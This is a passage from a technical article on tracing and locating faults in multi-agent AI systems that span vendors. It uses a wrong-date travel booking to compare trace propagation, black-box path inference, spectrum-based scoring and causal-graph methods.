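- Every span should have a parent in the trace. A missing parent means that someone removed a span or never recorded it.

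None of these tests can confirm what happened in the middle of the chain. Vendor 1 could return a span in which its agent sends "4 March" to vendor 2. The company could not contradict it, but vendor 2 could, because each vendor can record its own end of the call between them. If vendor 1's span has "4 March" and vendor 2's has "3 April", at least one record is wrong or something changed the message on the way. The two records together are better evidence than either alone, because each vendor would prefer the other to be at fault.

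If vendor 1 hands over spans only after a complaint, it can choose them with the complaint in mind. Sending the same kinds of span with every reply prevents this, because the vendor commits itself before anyone knows that the booking is wrong. A vendor that wants to send less could attach a hash of the complete trace to each reply and reveal the trace only in a dispute. A matching hash would show that the trace had not changed since the booking, but not that it was accurate in the first place. To check its accuracy, the customer or an independent auditor would need a contractual right of access to the vendor's systems.

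### Passing the trace context through MCP

All of this is easier if the identifiers reach the vendor in a form that its software expects. MCP's current specification defines one. Its maintainers published it on July 28, 2026, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reports. The identifiers travel inside the message, in the `_meta` field, under the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Baggage is a set of named values that accompanies a request, such as a user ID. Because the identifiers are part of the message, they also work when MCP runs over a local connection without web headers.

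Several programs did this before the specification covered it. According to Model Context Protocol's design record, the practice was written down to prevent small differences, such as a longer name for `traceparent`, from breaking traces. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agents, would document the same names for the same reason.

The release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a trace that starts in an application, follows a tool call into the MCP server and on to whatever the server calls, and appears as a single tree. This can work when one company runs everything or all parties send their spans to one store, but the specification does not require a vendor to send its spans anywhere. Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, part of the documentation for the protocol's Python library, explains that the client's and server's spans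 join automatically if both sides use the library, and that a server's operator can switch the spans off.

The release also deprecates MCP's logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client. Its replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, standard error. Logging will keep working in every version of the specification published within a year of this one. After that, a customer may stop receiving a server's log messages directly, while OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the server's operator sends it.

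### Trace headers in A2A

In the travel booking, the company reaches vendor 1 through A2A, not MCP. A2A can run over web requests, so the company's agent can add a `traceparent` header to its call. It could also put the trace identifiers in a message's free-form metadata or agree with the vendor on an extension. However, the A2A specification has no task field specifically for a trace identifier, and a vendor's agent can complete the task correctly under A2A without creating or returning any spans.

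The header also gives the vendor some information. The Model Context Protocol design record warns that trace context may include identifiers that link records, and the Kubernetes proposal puts a user identifier in the baggage, disguised if necessary. A company may want to remove such values before sending a request to the vendor, and it can do so while keeping the `traceparent` header.

### How many agents comply

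Most of the evidence that software passes on trace context comes from individual products. The documentation of Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, describes a function that adds trace context to MCP requests. A package for the Go programming language, documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), does the same. Greptime lists Datadog, a large monitoring company, among the first commercial platforms to support the newer conventions for generative AI.

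These examples show that the code exists, but not what share of agents or frameworks use it, or how many vendors keep an identifier that a customer sends. Greptime also cites an Elastic survey in which 89% of production users of OpenTelemetry rated vendor compliance "critical" or "very important". The survey measures what customers want, and Elastic sells monitoring software.

Real coverage is probably lower than a list of supporting products suggests. Traces often broke even inside the single company that Dang and colleagues studied. Failures can also go unnoticed. In Strands Agents, an error in passing on the trace context does not stop the tool call, because the designers do not want telemetry to interfere with the agent's work. That is sensible, but the customer gets the right answer with a broken trace, and may not notice until they need the trace.

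### Will shared conventions close the gap?

The optimistic view is that most of the gap is technical and will close as the conventions spread. Shah writes that passing the `traceparent` header lets engineers follow a request "regardless of network boundaries". Common libraries create the header and the spans with little work from the vendor, and large customers can make them a condition of purchase. Vendors also benefit, because good traces help them answer complaints quickly and prove when they are not at fault. In the booking above, vendor 2 would want to show that the request reached it with the wrong date.

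Vendor 1 would be less happy, and it would have other reasons to keep its spans private. The conventions provide fields for an agent's instructions and tool definitions, which together nearly describe the product. From the model's name and the number of tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge, a customer could estimate what vendor 1 pays for each booking. If the spans named vendor 2, the customer could also go to it directly.

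Vendors also have privacy and security reasons to withhold trace details. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments and results, like messages, may contain sensitive information. Vendor 1's agent may consult confidential agreements with airlines, or records that involve other customers. Jones and Blount argue for A2A's design on the grounds that a remote agent may reason over private context, and the same argument applies to its traces. An attacker could also use tool names, server addresses and instructions to work out how to manipulate the agent. Vendors will weigh these concerns differently, but standardizing the field names won't remove any of them.

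The conventions therefore help more with some kinds of failure than with others. If a booking takes two minutes or ends in an error, the names, times and error types of vendor 1's spans may be enough to locate the problem. Little of this information is secret except the names of tools and suppliers, which a vendor can replace with neutral labels. For such failures, shared conventions could supply most of the missing information if customers ask for the spans.

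The wrong date is harder to trace because the evidence is in the content of the messages. A contract could require vendors to share only part of that content. For a flight booking, each vendor could report the travel date it received and the date it passed on, without disclosing its prompts, its tools or the name of its model.

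## Inferring request paths from message records alone

If neither vendor shares its spans, the company can still record when its own messages leave and when replies arrive. Researchers have long tried to reconstruct request paths from such records, without adding code to the components. *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) addresses a situation much like the company's, in which businesses were buying systems with parts from several vendors, some of them competitors, and usually did not get the source code. Each vendor would help with delays inside its own part, but not necessarily with delays between parts.

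The two algorithms need little more than a list of messages with the time, sender and receiver of each. They treat every component, or node, as a black box and estimate how much delay it adds on each common path.

### The nesting algorithm

The nesting algorithm works for systems in which every call gets a reply. It pairs each call with its reply, then looks for calls that begin and end during another call. In the slow web request, A's call to C ran from 2 to 2,030 milliseconds, and C's call to E ran from 6 to 2,024. C called E while handling A's call, so A's call may have caused the call to E.

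On a busy system, C handles several calls at once. Suppose A calls C at 0 and 3 milliseconds, C calls E at 4 and 7, and E answers both calls before C answers either call from A. Each call to E could then belong to either call from A. The possible delays between A's call and C's call to E are 4 or 7 milliseconds for the call at 0, and 1 or 4 milliseconds for the call at 3.

The algorithm keeps a tally of such delays over the whole record. Each call to E has two possible parents here, so each possible delay adds half a point. The delay of 4 milliseconds comes up twice and gets a full point, while the others get half a point each. The algorithm therefore matches the call at 4 with the one at 0, and the call at 7 with the one at 3. It also lowers the score of a parent that already has another call running, so it is less likely to assign both calls to the same parent.

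The method fails when a component replies first and does related work afterwards. For example, a storage service may confirm a write and forward the data a second later, so the forwarding call does not fall inside any other call.

### The convolution algorithm

The convolution algorithm also handles messages that get no reply. It compares the messages that reach a node with those that leave it and looks for a recurring delay between them.

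Suppose that, in another system, messages reach a node B at 0, 10, 17 and 31 milliseconds and leave it at 3, 13, 20 and 34. The table shows every departure time minus every arrival time, with the true delays in bold.

| Arrives at (ms) | Leaves at 3 | Leaves at 13 | Leaves at 20 | Leaves at 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **3** | 13 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | −7 | **3** | 10 | 24 |
| 17 | −14 | −4 | **3** | 17 |
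| 31 | −28 | −18 | −11 | **3** |

The difference of 3 milliseconds occurs four times and every other difference once. To express this as a formula, let *in(t)* be 1 if a message arrives at time *t* and 0 otherwise, and let *out(t)* be the same for departures. The score of a delay *d* is then:

*C(d)* = Σ *in(t)* × *out(t + d)*, summed over all times *t*

Here *C*(3) is 4. Aguilera and colleagues accept a delay if its score is a peak several standard deviations (for example, four) above the average. Over the range from −28 to 34 milliseconds, the score for 3 milliseconds is about six standard deviations above the average. These four messages never overlap inside B, so an engineer could match them by eye, but the peak would also appear if hundreds of messages overlapped.

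Now suppose B is an AI agent, the arrival times are in seconds, and the four jobs take 3, 40, 9 and 75 seconds.

| Arrives at (s) | Leaves at 3 | Leaves at 26 | Leaves at 50 | Leaves at 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **3** | 26 | 50 | 106 |
| 10 | −7 | 16 | **40** | 96 |
| 17 | −14 | **9** | 33 | 89 |
| 31 | −28 | −5 | 19 | **75** |

All sixteen differences are distinct, so each scores 1 and there is no peak. The algorithm can count nearly equal delays as the same, but a window wide enough to include all four true delays would also include five false ones. More traffic would help if the agent's delays followed a stable pattern, but the scores would still form a broad hump. That would suggest that messages into B lead to messages out of it, without showing which message led to which.

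### Tests on generated records and email

Aguilera and colleagues generated message records for an imaginary web application and added a 200-millisecond delay at one web server. Both algorithms located the delay correctly. The nesting algorithm measured it as about 184 milliseconds and the convolution algorithm as 200. For about 200,000 messages, nesting took about two seconds of processor time, while convolution took almost two hours on a slower machine.

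The team also ran the convolution algorithm on real email. One researcher collected 11,683 incoming messages over two months, with the timestamps that each mail server had added. The false-positive rate was between 21% and 29%. When the team ignored paths with fewer than 100 messages, the false paths disappeared at all but the coarsest time setting, and the algorithm missed none of the frequent paths. Mail servers usually forward a message at once, so their delays were probably much steadier than an agent's would be.

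These records came from a generator, instrumented software or mail headers, not from watching a network, and the team removed the information that would have revealed the paths. This let them check the answers, but the tests show little about how hard it is to collect the messages. When the team simulated missing messages, losing fewer than 1% made no difference to the nesting algorithm, and its results remained acceptable up to a loss of about 10%.

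### WAP5 and systems spread over the internet

The 2003 work mainly targeted local networks, where messages spend almost no time in transit. In 2006, *WAP5* (Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues) extended the approach to wide-area systems. It used a small library on every machine to record when each program sent or received data, but not the data itself. With timestamps from both ends of each message, it could separate network delays from delays inside a node.

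For each message that leaves a node, WAP5 estimates how likely each earlier incoming message is to have caused it. It multiplies these probabilities along a path, so a path with links with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.72. If a link has a probability near 0.5, WAP5 builds one version of the path with the link and one without it.

The researchers applied WAP5 to CoDeeN and Coral, two networks that deliver web content from many locations, and to a company's incident-monitoring system. One path WAP5 found in Coral matched a path in a published description of that network, which is encouraging but does not establish an accuracy rate. The operators of CoDeeN and Coral installed the library on all their machines on PlanetLab, a platform for such experiments, and sent back a few hours of records. WAP5 could cover a wide area because the people who controlled the machines had agreed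 to help.

WAP5 also assumes that each message has at most one cause. Suppose vendor 1's agent asks for fares, hotel prices and the company's travel rules, and answers only when it has all three. WAP5 would attribute the answer to just one of these replies, probably the last. Work that a timer starts appears to have no cause.

### TraceWeaver and the path of a single request

A common path helps an engineer who wants to know where a system is usually slow. To investigate one failure, the engineer needs the path of one particular request. Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024), in *TraceWeaver*, try to recover it from the start and end times of calls, plus a call graph that shows which other services each service calls and in what order. At each service, TraceWeaver works as follows:

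1. For every incoming request, it lists the sets of outgoing calls that could belong to it. The calls must start after the request arrives, finish before its reply leaves and follow the known order.
2. It estimates how long the service usually takes between one event and the next, such as between receiving a request and making its first call.
3. It scores each possible match by how probable its delays are under that estimate.
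4. It chooses the combination of matches with the best total score, without using any outgoing call twice.
5. It uses the chosen matches to improve the estimate of the delays, and repeats the scoring.

The average delay in step 2 can be calculated without knowing which messages belong together, because it equals the average departure time minus the average arrival time. For the agent with the four irregular delays, this gives 46.25 − 14.5 = 31.75 seconds, which is exactly the true average.

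TraceWeaver's initial estimate is a bell curve around this average, which favors matches with similar delays. Given only the arrival and departure times in the table, the curve would favor pairing the request at 10 seconds with the message at 26, and the request at 17 with the message at 50. That swaps two requests, so someone investigating a wrong ticket could read the record of a different booking. In later rounds TraceWeaver uses a more flexible curve, but it fits that curve to the earlier matches and has little chance of correcting a mistake with only four messages.

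TraceWeaver does well with more regular services. On three small test applications, it reconstructed 93% of traces correctly, compared with 70% for the best alternative. The applications had 6, 14 and 7 services, not counting databases and caches, and ran on three virtual machines. On Alibaba's production traces, accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%.

The Alibaba data contained only 0.5% of requests, so few overlapped and matching was very easy. To make the test harder, Ashok and colleagues moved the requests closer together in time while keeping each service's real delays. They used the 15 most common call graphs and sorted the requests by call graph beforehand, so TraceWeaver did not have to work out which graph applied. The result is good evidence of how TraceWeaver performs on busy services when the call graph is already known.

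Occasional errors matter less for questions about a group of requests. In one test, Ashok and colleagues slowed two services in a hotel-booking application by 40 milliseconds for a random 10% of requests. TraceWeaver's traces correctly showed that both services were responsible for the slowest 2% of bookings.

Inferring a request's path afterwards restores only the record of where it went. Dang and colleagues point out that a request's context also carries deadlines, identity and priority labels, which have to reach the work while it is running. This limitation matters little for finding a past fault.

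### Watching threads from inside the operating system

*Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFlow as tracing in "zero code". DeepFlow collects its data with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. There they can observe an application's network activity without changes to the application.

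When a thread receives a request and then sends a call, DeepFlow treats the call as part of that request, as the earlier system vPath did. According to *Transparently Capturing Request Execution Path for Anomaly Detection* (2020), vPath assumes that a thread waits for the reply to each message before doing anything else, and that the thread that receives a request makes all the resulting calls.

Many modern programs don't work this way. A thread may receive request 1, start reading a file for it and accept request 2 while the disk is busy. When the file is ready, the thread makes the call for request 1, but the rule attributes it to request 2. *Unlock Observability for APISIX with DeepFlow* (2024), from the makers of the Apache APISIX web gateway, warns that DeepFlow's automatic tracing may break when a service divides its work among a pool of threads, and recommends adding ordinary instrumentation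 in that case.

Ashok and colleagues found that the thread rule was about 80% accurate at low load and much less accurate as load rose. They tested their own version of vPath as a stand-in for both vPath and DeepFlow. When they did not know which thread had finally handled a request, they treated all requests as handled by one thread. Their results therefore show how fragile the rule is in applications where the handling thread is unknown, and DeepFlow itself might do better in other applications.

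Researchers are still working on this problem. *CrossTrace* (2025) covers linking spans across threads and services, and *Nahida* describes another tracer that follows requests inside the kernel. *FlowScope* reports that existing tools of this kind frequently produce distorted traces when a service handles requests concurrently, especially if it does not wait for each reply. Agent software is likely to be a hard case, because a program that waits many seconds for a model has good reason to work on other requests in the meantime.

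### The messages around a vendor's agent

All these methods need to observe messages on both sides of a component. In the travel booking, vendor 1's messages to vendor 2 pass between machines that the company cannot monitor at the network or kernel level. The company has no outgoing messages to match with its request, so no algorithm can infer from its record that vendor 2 exists. The nesting algorithm's tolerance for lost messages doesn't help, because every message on one side of the component is missing. Vendor 1 can observe both sides of its own agent, but it can also instrument the agent, so it doesn't need to infer the path.

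A partial exception is that Vendor 1's agent may call back into the company's systems, for instance to look up the travel rules. The company can then see some of the messages leaving the agent as well as those entering it, and could try to match them by their timing. Giving the agent a booking number to include in each call would work better. Google's engineers preferred identifiers for Dapper partly because statistical inference needs more data to be accurate.

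Traffic is less of an obstacle. A few hundred bookings a day would soon exceed the 100 messages per path that gave reliable results in the email test. That could be enough data to learn the usual path, but Aguilera and colleagues warn that the convolution algorithm cannot find rare events, and the wrong ticket may be one. Very light traffic can make matching easier, because a request that runs alone has only one possible match. TraceWeaver learns the call graph this way, by running requests one at a time in a test environment. The company could send vendor 1 one test booking at a time, but other customers' requests would still overlap with it inside vendor 1's system.

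Stable delays are harder to get from AI agents. An agent's delay depends on how many times it calls a model, how much text the model writes and whether a tool has to run again, so it probably varies much more than the delay of a service that runs the same code each time. If vendor 1 switches to a faster model, the delays an analyst learned last month no longer apply. None of these studies measured accuracy on AI agents, so the size of the effect is unknown.

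The sequence of calls may also change from one request to the next. Ashok and colleagues say that TraceWeaver can handle a request that skips some expected calls, for example because the answer is cached. It cannot yet handle services that process a request's content to decide what to call, as agents normally do.

### A correct path to a wrong ticket

Aguilera and colleagues built their tools to find delays, and they say explicitly that the tools are not meant to check whether a system behaves correctly or to diagnose the causes of faulty behavior. Even if the company recovered the full path of the wrong booking, it would not learn where the date changed, just as with a trace that lacks message content. Ashok and colleagues suggest that future versions of TraceWeaver compare the contents of requests, but this is meant to match calls more accurately, and a correctly matched call can still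 contain the wrong date.

The company would still learn from the path that vendor 2 had handled the booking, and could then ask vendor 2 which date it had received. But if every booking passes through both vendors, the path alone gives no reason to suspect one more than the other.

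## Ranking suspect services by comparing traces

In most large applications, requests take different paths, so an analyst can compare the traces of failed requests with those of successful ones. If most slow requests passed through one service and most fast requests did not, that service is a good suspect, even if the analyst does not know what it does.

The idea comes from a software testing technique called spectrum-based fault localization. A programmer runs many tests, records which lines of code each test executes, and looks for lines that run often in failing tests but rarely in passing ones. With microservices, traces take the place of tests and services take the place of lines of code.

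### The Ochiai score

Suppose an online shop has 100 traces, of which 20 are abnormal. For each service, the analyst counts the abnormal traces that contain it (*a*) and the normal traces that contain it (*n*). With *F* for the total number of abnormal traces, the Ochiai score is:

score = *a* / √(*F* × (*a* + *n*))

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists it among five commonly used formulas of this kind. The table applies it to four services, using invented counts.

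| Service | Abnormal traces (of 20) | Normal traces (of 80) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 18 | 2 | 18 / √(20 × 20) | 0.90 |
| Front end | 20 | 80 | 20 / √(20 × 100) | 0.45 |
| Search | 12 | 48 | 12 / √(20 × 60) | 0.35 |
| Gift cards | 2 | 0 | 2 / √(20 × 2) | 0.32 |

The score combines the share of abnormal traces that contain the service with the share of the service's traces that are abnormal. It is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For the stock service, both shares are 90%. The front end is in every abnormal trace, but only 20% of its traces are abnormal. Every trace with the gift-card service is abnormal, but there are only two of them, so they account for little of the problem.

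The scores only rank the services. A score of 0.90 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the stock service is at fault, and the search service gets 0.35 even though it occurs equally often in both groups. The stock service also leaves two abnormal traces unexplained, which may have another cause or be mislabeled.

### Labels and the baseline

For slow requests, the labels usually come from a comparison with normal operation. A common rule labels a request abnormal if its latency is more than three standard deviations above the average for normal requests. If that average is 45 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 60 milliseconds, far below the two seconds that E's failing disk held up one request. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* notes that this rule assumes normal values follow a bell curve.

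The baseline has to come from a period when nothing was wrong. *TraceDiag* (2023), which diagnoses delays in a large email system, compares latencies from such a period with those during the incident. If the normal period already contains the fault, or if a new release has since changed how fast the services are, the labels will be unreliable.

An agent's irregular delays make the limit very loose. The agent's four jobs in the earlier example took 3, 40, 9 and 75 seconds, which gives an average of about 32 seconds and a standard deviation of about 33. Under the rule, any job of up to 131 seconds would count as normal. Four jobs are too few for a real baseline, but more jobs would not tighten the limit if the delays still varied as much.

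The comparison also needs enough traces in both groups, and sampling may leave too few of a rare fault.

### Weighted traces and sets of services

Plain counting gives every abnormal trace the same weight. But an abnormal trace that contains three services narrows the search more than one that contains thirty. *MicroRank* (2021) tries to use such differences. Its input is a set of traces, and it works as follows:

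1. An anomaly detector notices that requests have become slow and starts the analysis.
2. MicroRank calculates an expected latency for the traces and uses it to separate the abnormal ones from the normal ones.
3. It runs PageRank on each group. PageRank is the algorithm with which Google originally ranked web pages, and it passes weight along the links of a network. If a trace divides its weight equally among its services, each service in a trace of three gets a third, and each service in a trace of thirty gets a thirtieth.
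4. It multiplies these weights into the counts and calculates a suspiciousness score for each service.

Descriptions differ on whether the third step treats all requests equally. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* (2024), a survey, criticizes MicroRank for doing so, while MicroRank's own summary describes using PageRank to distinguish more important traces from less important ones. The developers tested MicroRank on an open-source application and a production system. They report that it finds 6% to 22% more of the root causes than earlier methods and also works when two faults occur at once.

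TraceRCA (2021) looks for suspicious sets of services, which helps when a fault appears only in one combination of services. Suppose C sends E unusually large requests, while other services send E small ones that it handles easily. E might then appear in 18 of 20 abnormal traces and 40 normal ones, while C and E appear together in the same 18 abnormal traces and only one normal one.

According to the survey, TraceRCA scores a set with the Jaccard index, which reflects the same two shares as the Ochiai score. In its usual form, the index divides the number of abnormal traces that contain the set by the number of traces that are abnormal, contain the set, or both. E alone scores 18 / (20 + 40) = 0.30, and the pair scores 18 / (20 + 1) = 0.86. TraceRCA then has to turn the sets into a ranking of single services, because an engineer needs to know whether to call C's team or E's.

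### A learned model of normal traces

TraceAnomaly (2020) doesn't need a group of failed requests. It trains a neural network on traces from normal operation, without labels from an engineer, and the network then estimates how probable a new trace is. Each trace becomes a list of response times, with one entry for each chain of calls. For the request that starts at A, the list would look like this:

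| Chain of calls | Normal request (ms) | Request with the failing disk (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 2,036 |
| A → B | 12 | 12 |
| A → C | 37 | 2,028 |
| A → C → D | 15 | 15 |
| A → C → E | 27 | 2,018 |

The network gives the right-hand list a very low probability. Three of its times are out of range, and they lie along one chain that ends at E, so E is the suspect. One failed request is enough to identify a suspect, provided the network was trained on many normal requests that made the same calls.

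That condition is hard to meet with agents. An agent may call a tool twice on one booking and not at all on the next, so a good run can produce a list unlike any in the training data, and the network would flag it.

### Results in RCAEval

Published results for such methods usually come from the teams that built them. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested MicroRank and TraceRCA on Train Ticket, a ticket-booking application with 64 services, using deliberately introduced faults. The table gives Top@1, the share of failures for which a method ranks the true root cause first.

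| Introduced fault | MicroRank | TraceRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Processor overload | 21% | 64% |
| Memory leak | 25% | 63% |
| Disk overload | 0% | 64% |
| Socket overload | 30% | 60% |
| Network delay | 8% | 85% |
| Lost network packets | 14% | 57% |
| Average | 16% | 66% |

TraceRCA did best on network delays, which show up directly in span length. MicroRank did poorly on these delays, although it was built for latency problems.

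Even these figures are too high. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran both methods and found that they crash on the same 17 of the 90 Train Ticket cases. Their results match the published averages only when those cases are left out. TraceRCA was right in 48 cases, which is 66% of the 73 it completed but 53% of all 90. MicroRank's accuracy falls to 12% when all 90 are counted.

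On Online Boutique, a shop with 12 services, Hu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10% for TraceRCA and 0% for MicroRank. A blind guess would be right about 8% of the time. The study used the versions that come with RCAEval without tuning them to each application, so tuning might help. The small number of services may also lower the scores, since requests that share most of their services offer less contrast. RCAEval does not include TraceAnomaly, so there is no comparable score for it.

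### When the counts cannot separate the suspects

If services C, D and E always appear in the same traces, they have identical counts, and no formula based on those counts can rank E above the others. The span durations can break the tie, because they show that C spent nearly all its time waiting for E, but the basic method does not use them. *Failure Diagnosis in Microservice Systems* lists this as a weakness of spectrum analysis, which labels each trace as a whole normal or abnormal and ignores the latency and status code of each service.

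A single failure causes a different problem, because the formula then ranks services only by how rare they are in normal traces. For every service in the one abnormal trace, *a* and *F* are both 1, so the score reduces to 1 / √(1 + *n*). A service that occurs in no normal trace scores 1.00, one that occurs in three scores 0.50, and one that occurs in 99 scores 0.10. The rarest service may have caused the failure, but it would rank first even if it had not.

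Some faults never cause a trace to be labelled abnormal. If a service quickly returns a wrong price with a success code, its traces look like all the others, so *F* is zero and the method has nothing to compare. If a few unrelated requests are slow at the same time, the method will compare those with the rest and return a seemingly reliable ranking for the wrong problem.

The travel booking has all these difficulties. Suppose the company books 300 flights in a day and six tickets have the wrong date. Those six bookings took no longer than the others and reported no errors, so labels based on latency or error codes would miss them all. An employee might find and label them, but every booking passed through the company's agent, vendor 1's agent and vendor 2's fare agent, so all three get the same score, 6 / √(6 × 300) = 0.14.

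The tasks also differ. Booking a round trip with two stopovers takes longer than booking a single flight and may need more calls, so an average over all bookings describes none of them well. The company can limit the comparison to similar trips, but each group then contains fewer bookings and perhaps no failures.

### Comparing the content of bookings

These difficulties are less serious for an agent that does one narrow task very often. A program can label all 300 bookings by comparing the date on each ticket with the date the employee asked for, without looking at latency. To get contrast between traces, the company can count features of the request instead of services. These can include how its agent wrote the date, since the company has its own copy of each message to vendor 1.

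Suppose the company's agent spelled out the month in 260 messages and wrote the date only in digits in the other 40. In 15 of those 40, the day was 12 or lower, so a reader could mistake it for the month.

| Feature of the booking | Wrong tickets (of 6) | Correct tickets (of 294) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed through vendor 1's agent | 6 | 294 | 0.14 |
| Date in digits | 6 | 34 | 0.39 |
| Date in digits, day 12 or lower | 6 | 9 | 0.63 |
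| Ticket shows a different date from the request | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row has a perfect score but only restates the definition of a wrong ticket. The row above it is useful because the company can tell its agent to write out the month, although it still doesn't know whether vendor 1, vendor 2 or the booking system misread the ambiguous dates.

*SemLoc* (2026) uses a similar approach to find faults in ordinary programs, but it calculates Ochiai scores for checks on a program's values instead of for lines of code. In one example, two of four tests fail. Only the failing tests violate a check on the output, so that check scores 1.00, but it only confirms that the output is wrong. All four tests violate a check on an earlier value, which scores 0.71. SemLoc gives the earlier check twice the weight (0.6 against 0.3), so the line connected with it becomes the main suspect. Without a similar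 rule, a company that compares bookings will always rank the symptom first.

The number of failures still limits what the company can learn. With six failures, an irrelevant feature that half of all bookings share has a one in 64 chance of appearing in every wrong ticket, so a program that tests hundreds of features will find a few coincidences. With one failure, anything unique to that booking scores 1.00, including the employee's name. If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong, the company needs more than two months to collect 20 failures at 300 bookings a day, and Vendor 1 may have changed its agent several times by then.

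### Running the same task again

A company without many similar tasks to compare can run one task repeatedly. FAMAS, the method in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, starts from a single failed run of a multi-agent system and has the agents attempt the same task 20 more times. Agents vary in what they do, so some attempts may succeed. A language model then reduces every step to the agent, its action and the resulting state, and groups steps that differ only in wording. Without this grouping, nearly every step would be unique, leaving almost no repeated steps to count.

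In one task, the agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. In the original run, they searched the web with a poor description and got the wrong results. Later attempts that failed often included the same search, while the successful ones used a better one.

FAMAS scores each step with a formula based on the arithmetic mean of the two shares that Ochiai combines. It also adjusts for agents that are more active than others and for actions that an agent repeats. Ge and colleagues tested it on 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and action. For comparison, they had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, read the logs with six prompts, some of which included the task's known answer.

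| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, best prompt for each column | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Ochiai score on the repeated runs | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

FAMAS is clearly better than chance, but it picks the wrong action in about seven of ten cases. Its lead over GPT-4o also depends on one system, Magentic-One. On that system's 58 runs, which are often long, FAMAS found the correct action in 41.4% of cases and GPT-4o in at most 8.8%. On the 126 short runs from other systems, GPT-4o did slightly better when its prompt included the task's correct answer, at 25.5% against 23.8%. The adjustments to the formula may also work well partly because they suit these particular runs. Ge and colleagues compared values of the formula's main setting on the same 184 runs that they used for the headline result. Values from 0.90 to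 0.95 did best, and the headline result used 0.9.

Another formula in the experiment, Tarantula, identified the correct agent in only 2.7% of cases, mainly because it divides by the number of successful runs, which is zero when every attempt fails. Ochiai still returns a ranking in that situation, but *n* is always zero, so the score depends only on how many failed runs contain the action. Harmless steps that occur in every run, such as making a plan, then tie for first place or come close.

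FAMAS was less accurate with fewer repetitions. It found the correct action in an average of 46 runs with five attempts, compared with 54 with 20 attempts. With 20 attempts, one diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, almost all of it for running the agents and processing their logs. That may be acceptable for research questions, but repeating the travel booking 20 times could buy 20 tickets, unless the vendors offer a test mode that behaves like the real service.

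### Comparing runs across different tasks

Repeating one task gives little evidence of which problems recur in other tasks. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies an Ochiai-type score across several related tasks. Its method, SkillMorph, improves "skills", which are packages of instructions that a coding agent reads before starting work. The agent attempts each task three times, and automatic tests decide whether each attempt succeeded. SkillMorph adds up the counts across all the tasks, so an action that is harmless in most of them gets a low score even if it occurs in the failed runs of one.

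SkillMorph also treats successful runs differently from ordinary spectrum analysis, which counts every action in a successful run as evidence of normal behavior. Agents often make a mistake, correct it and still pass. SkillMorph therefore has a language model examine the steps just before and after each action, and it counts an action that introduced an error as evidence of failure even if the run succeeded. A vendor could do the same with its agent's traces, but a customer who sees only the final reply has no trace to examine.

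After ranking the actions, SkillMorph uses a language model to find and rewrite the instructions that led to the ten most suspicious actions. In a test with 49 skills, the agent's success rate on tasks that SkillMorph had not used rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. The best competing method reached 89.4%. These figures measure the quality of the rewritten instructions, so they are only indirect evidence that the ranking found the right actions. But they suggest that related tasks can provide useful contrast even when no two are identical, as long as a program can check each result.

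Agent researchers are also beginning to publish the baselines that such methods need. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces from five multi-agent systems. It covers ten types of injected runtime faults and includes matching fault-free runs. The paper leaves tests of methods that don't use a language model to future work, so it does not show how well spectrum analysis performs.

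### The customer's labels and the vendor's spans

FAMAS and SkillMorph both work from a full record of what the agents did. When a hop goes to a vendor's agent, the company knows which tickets were wrong, but vendor 1 has the spans. The company could send vendor 1 the A2A task identifiers of the six wrong bookings and a few hundred correct ones. If vendor 1 stores these identifiers with its traces, it can look for steps that are common in the wrong bookings and rare in the correct ones, such as a call to a particular date-conversion tool.

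Vendor 1 would not have to share its traces, which makes this easier to agree on than a shared store. Vendor 1 would also get better labels than it could produce alone, since its own records list all 300 tasks as "completed". The company would still have to trust vendor 1's report of the comparison, but the company could use the dates on later tickets to check whether the errors stop after a repair.

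## Locating faults with causal graphs built from metrics

Services that always appear in the same traces, such as C, D and E, get identical counts, so comparing traces cannot distinguish them. Traces also leave out anything off the request's path, such as another program that uses up a shared machine's memory. Metrics can help with both problems, because a monitoring system records them separately for every service. But one fault can make dozens of metrics abnormal at once. Causal methods are designed to identify which of them are abnormal only because another one is.

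Most of these methods first obtain a causal graph, in which each node is a metric and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and then search the graph for the place where the trouble began. In the failing-disk example, the arrows run from E's disk to E's latency, then to C's latency and A's latency. The arrows between latencies therefore point the opposite way from the calls.

### Learning the arrows from data

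Pham and colleagues call the Peter-Clark (PC) algorithm arguably the most popular way to learn a causal graph from data. It relies on conditional independence tests, which check whether two metrics are still related once the values of certain other metrics are known. For the latencies of A, C, D and E, it works as follows:

1. PC links every pair of metrics.
2. It removes the link between D and E, because their latencies vary independently of each other.
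3. It removes the link between A and E. Their latencies rise and fall together, but only because both move with C's. Among moments when C took equally long, E's latency gives no further information about A's. The link between A and D goes for the same reason.
4. It looks for pairs that are unrelated until a third metric is known. If C was slow and D was quick, E was probably slow, so D and E become related once C's latency is known. This happens when two causes share an effect, so PC draws arrows from D to C and from E to C.
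5. It draws an arrow from C to A. The opposite arrow would make A and E two independent causes of C, and step 3 has ruled that out.

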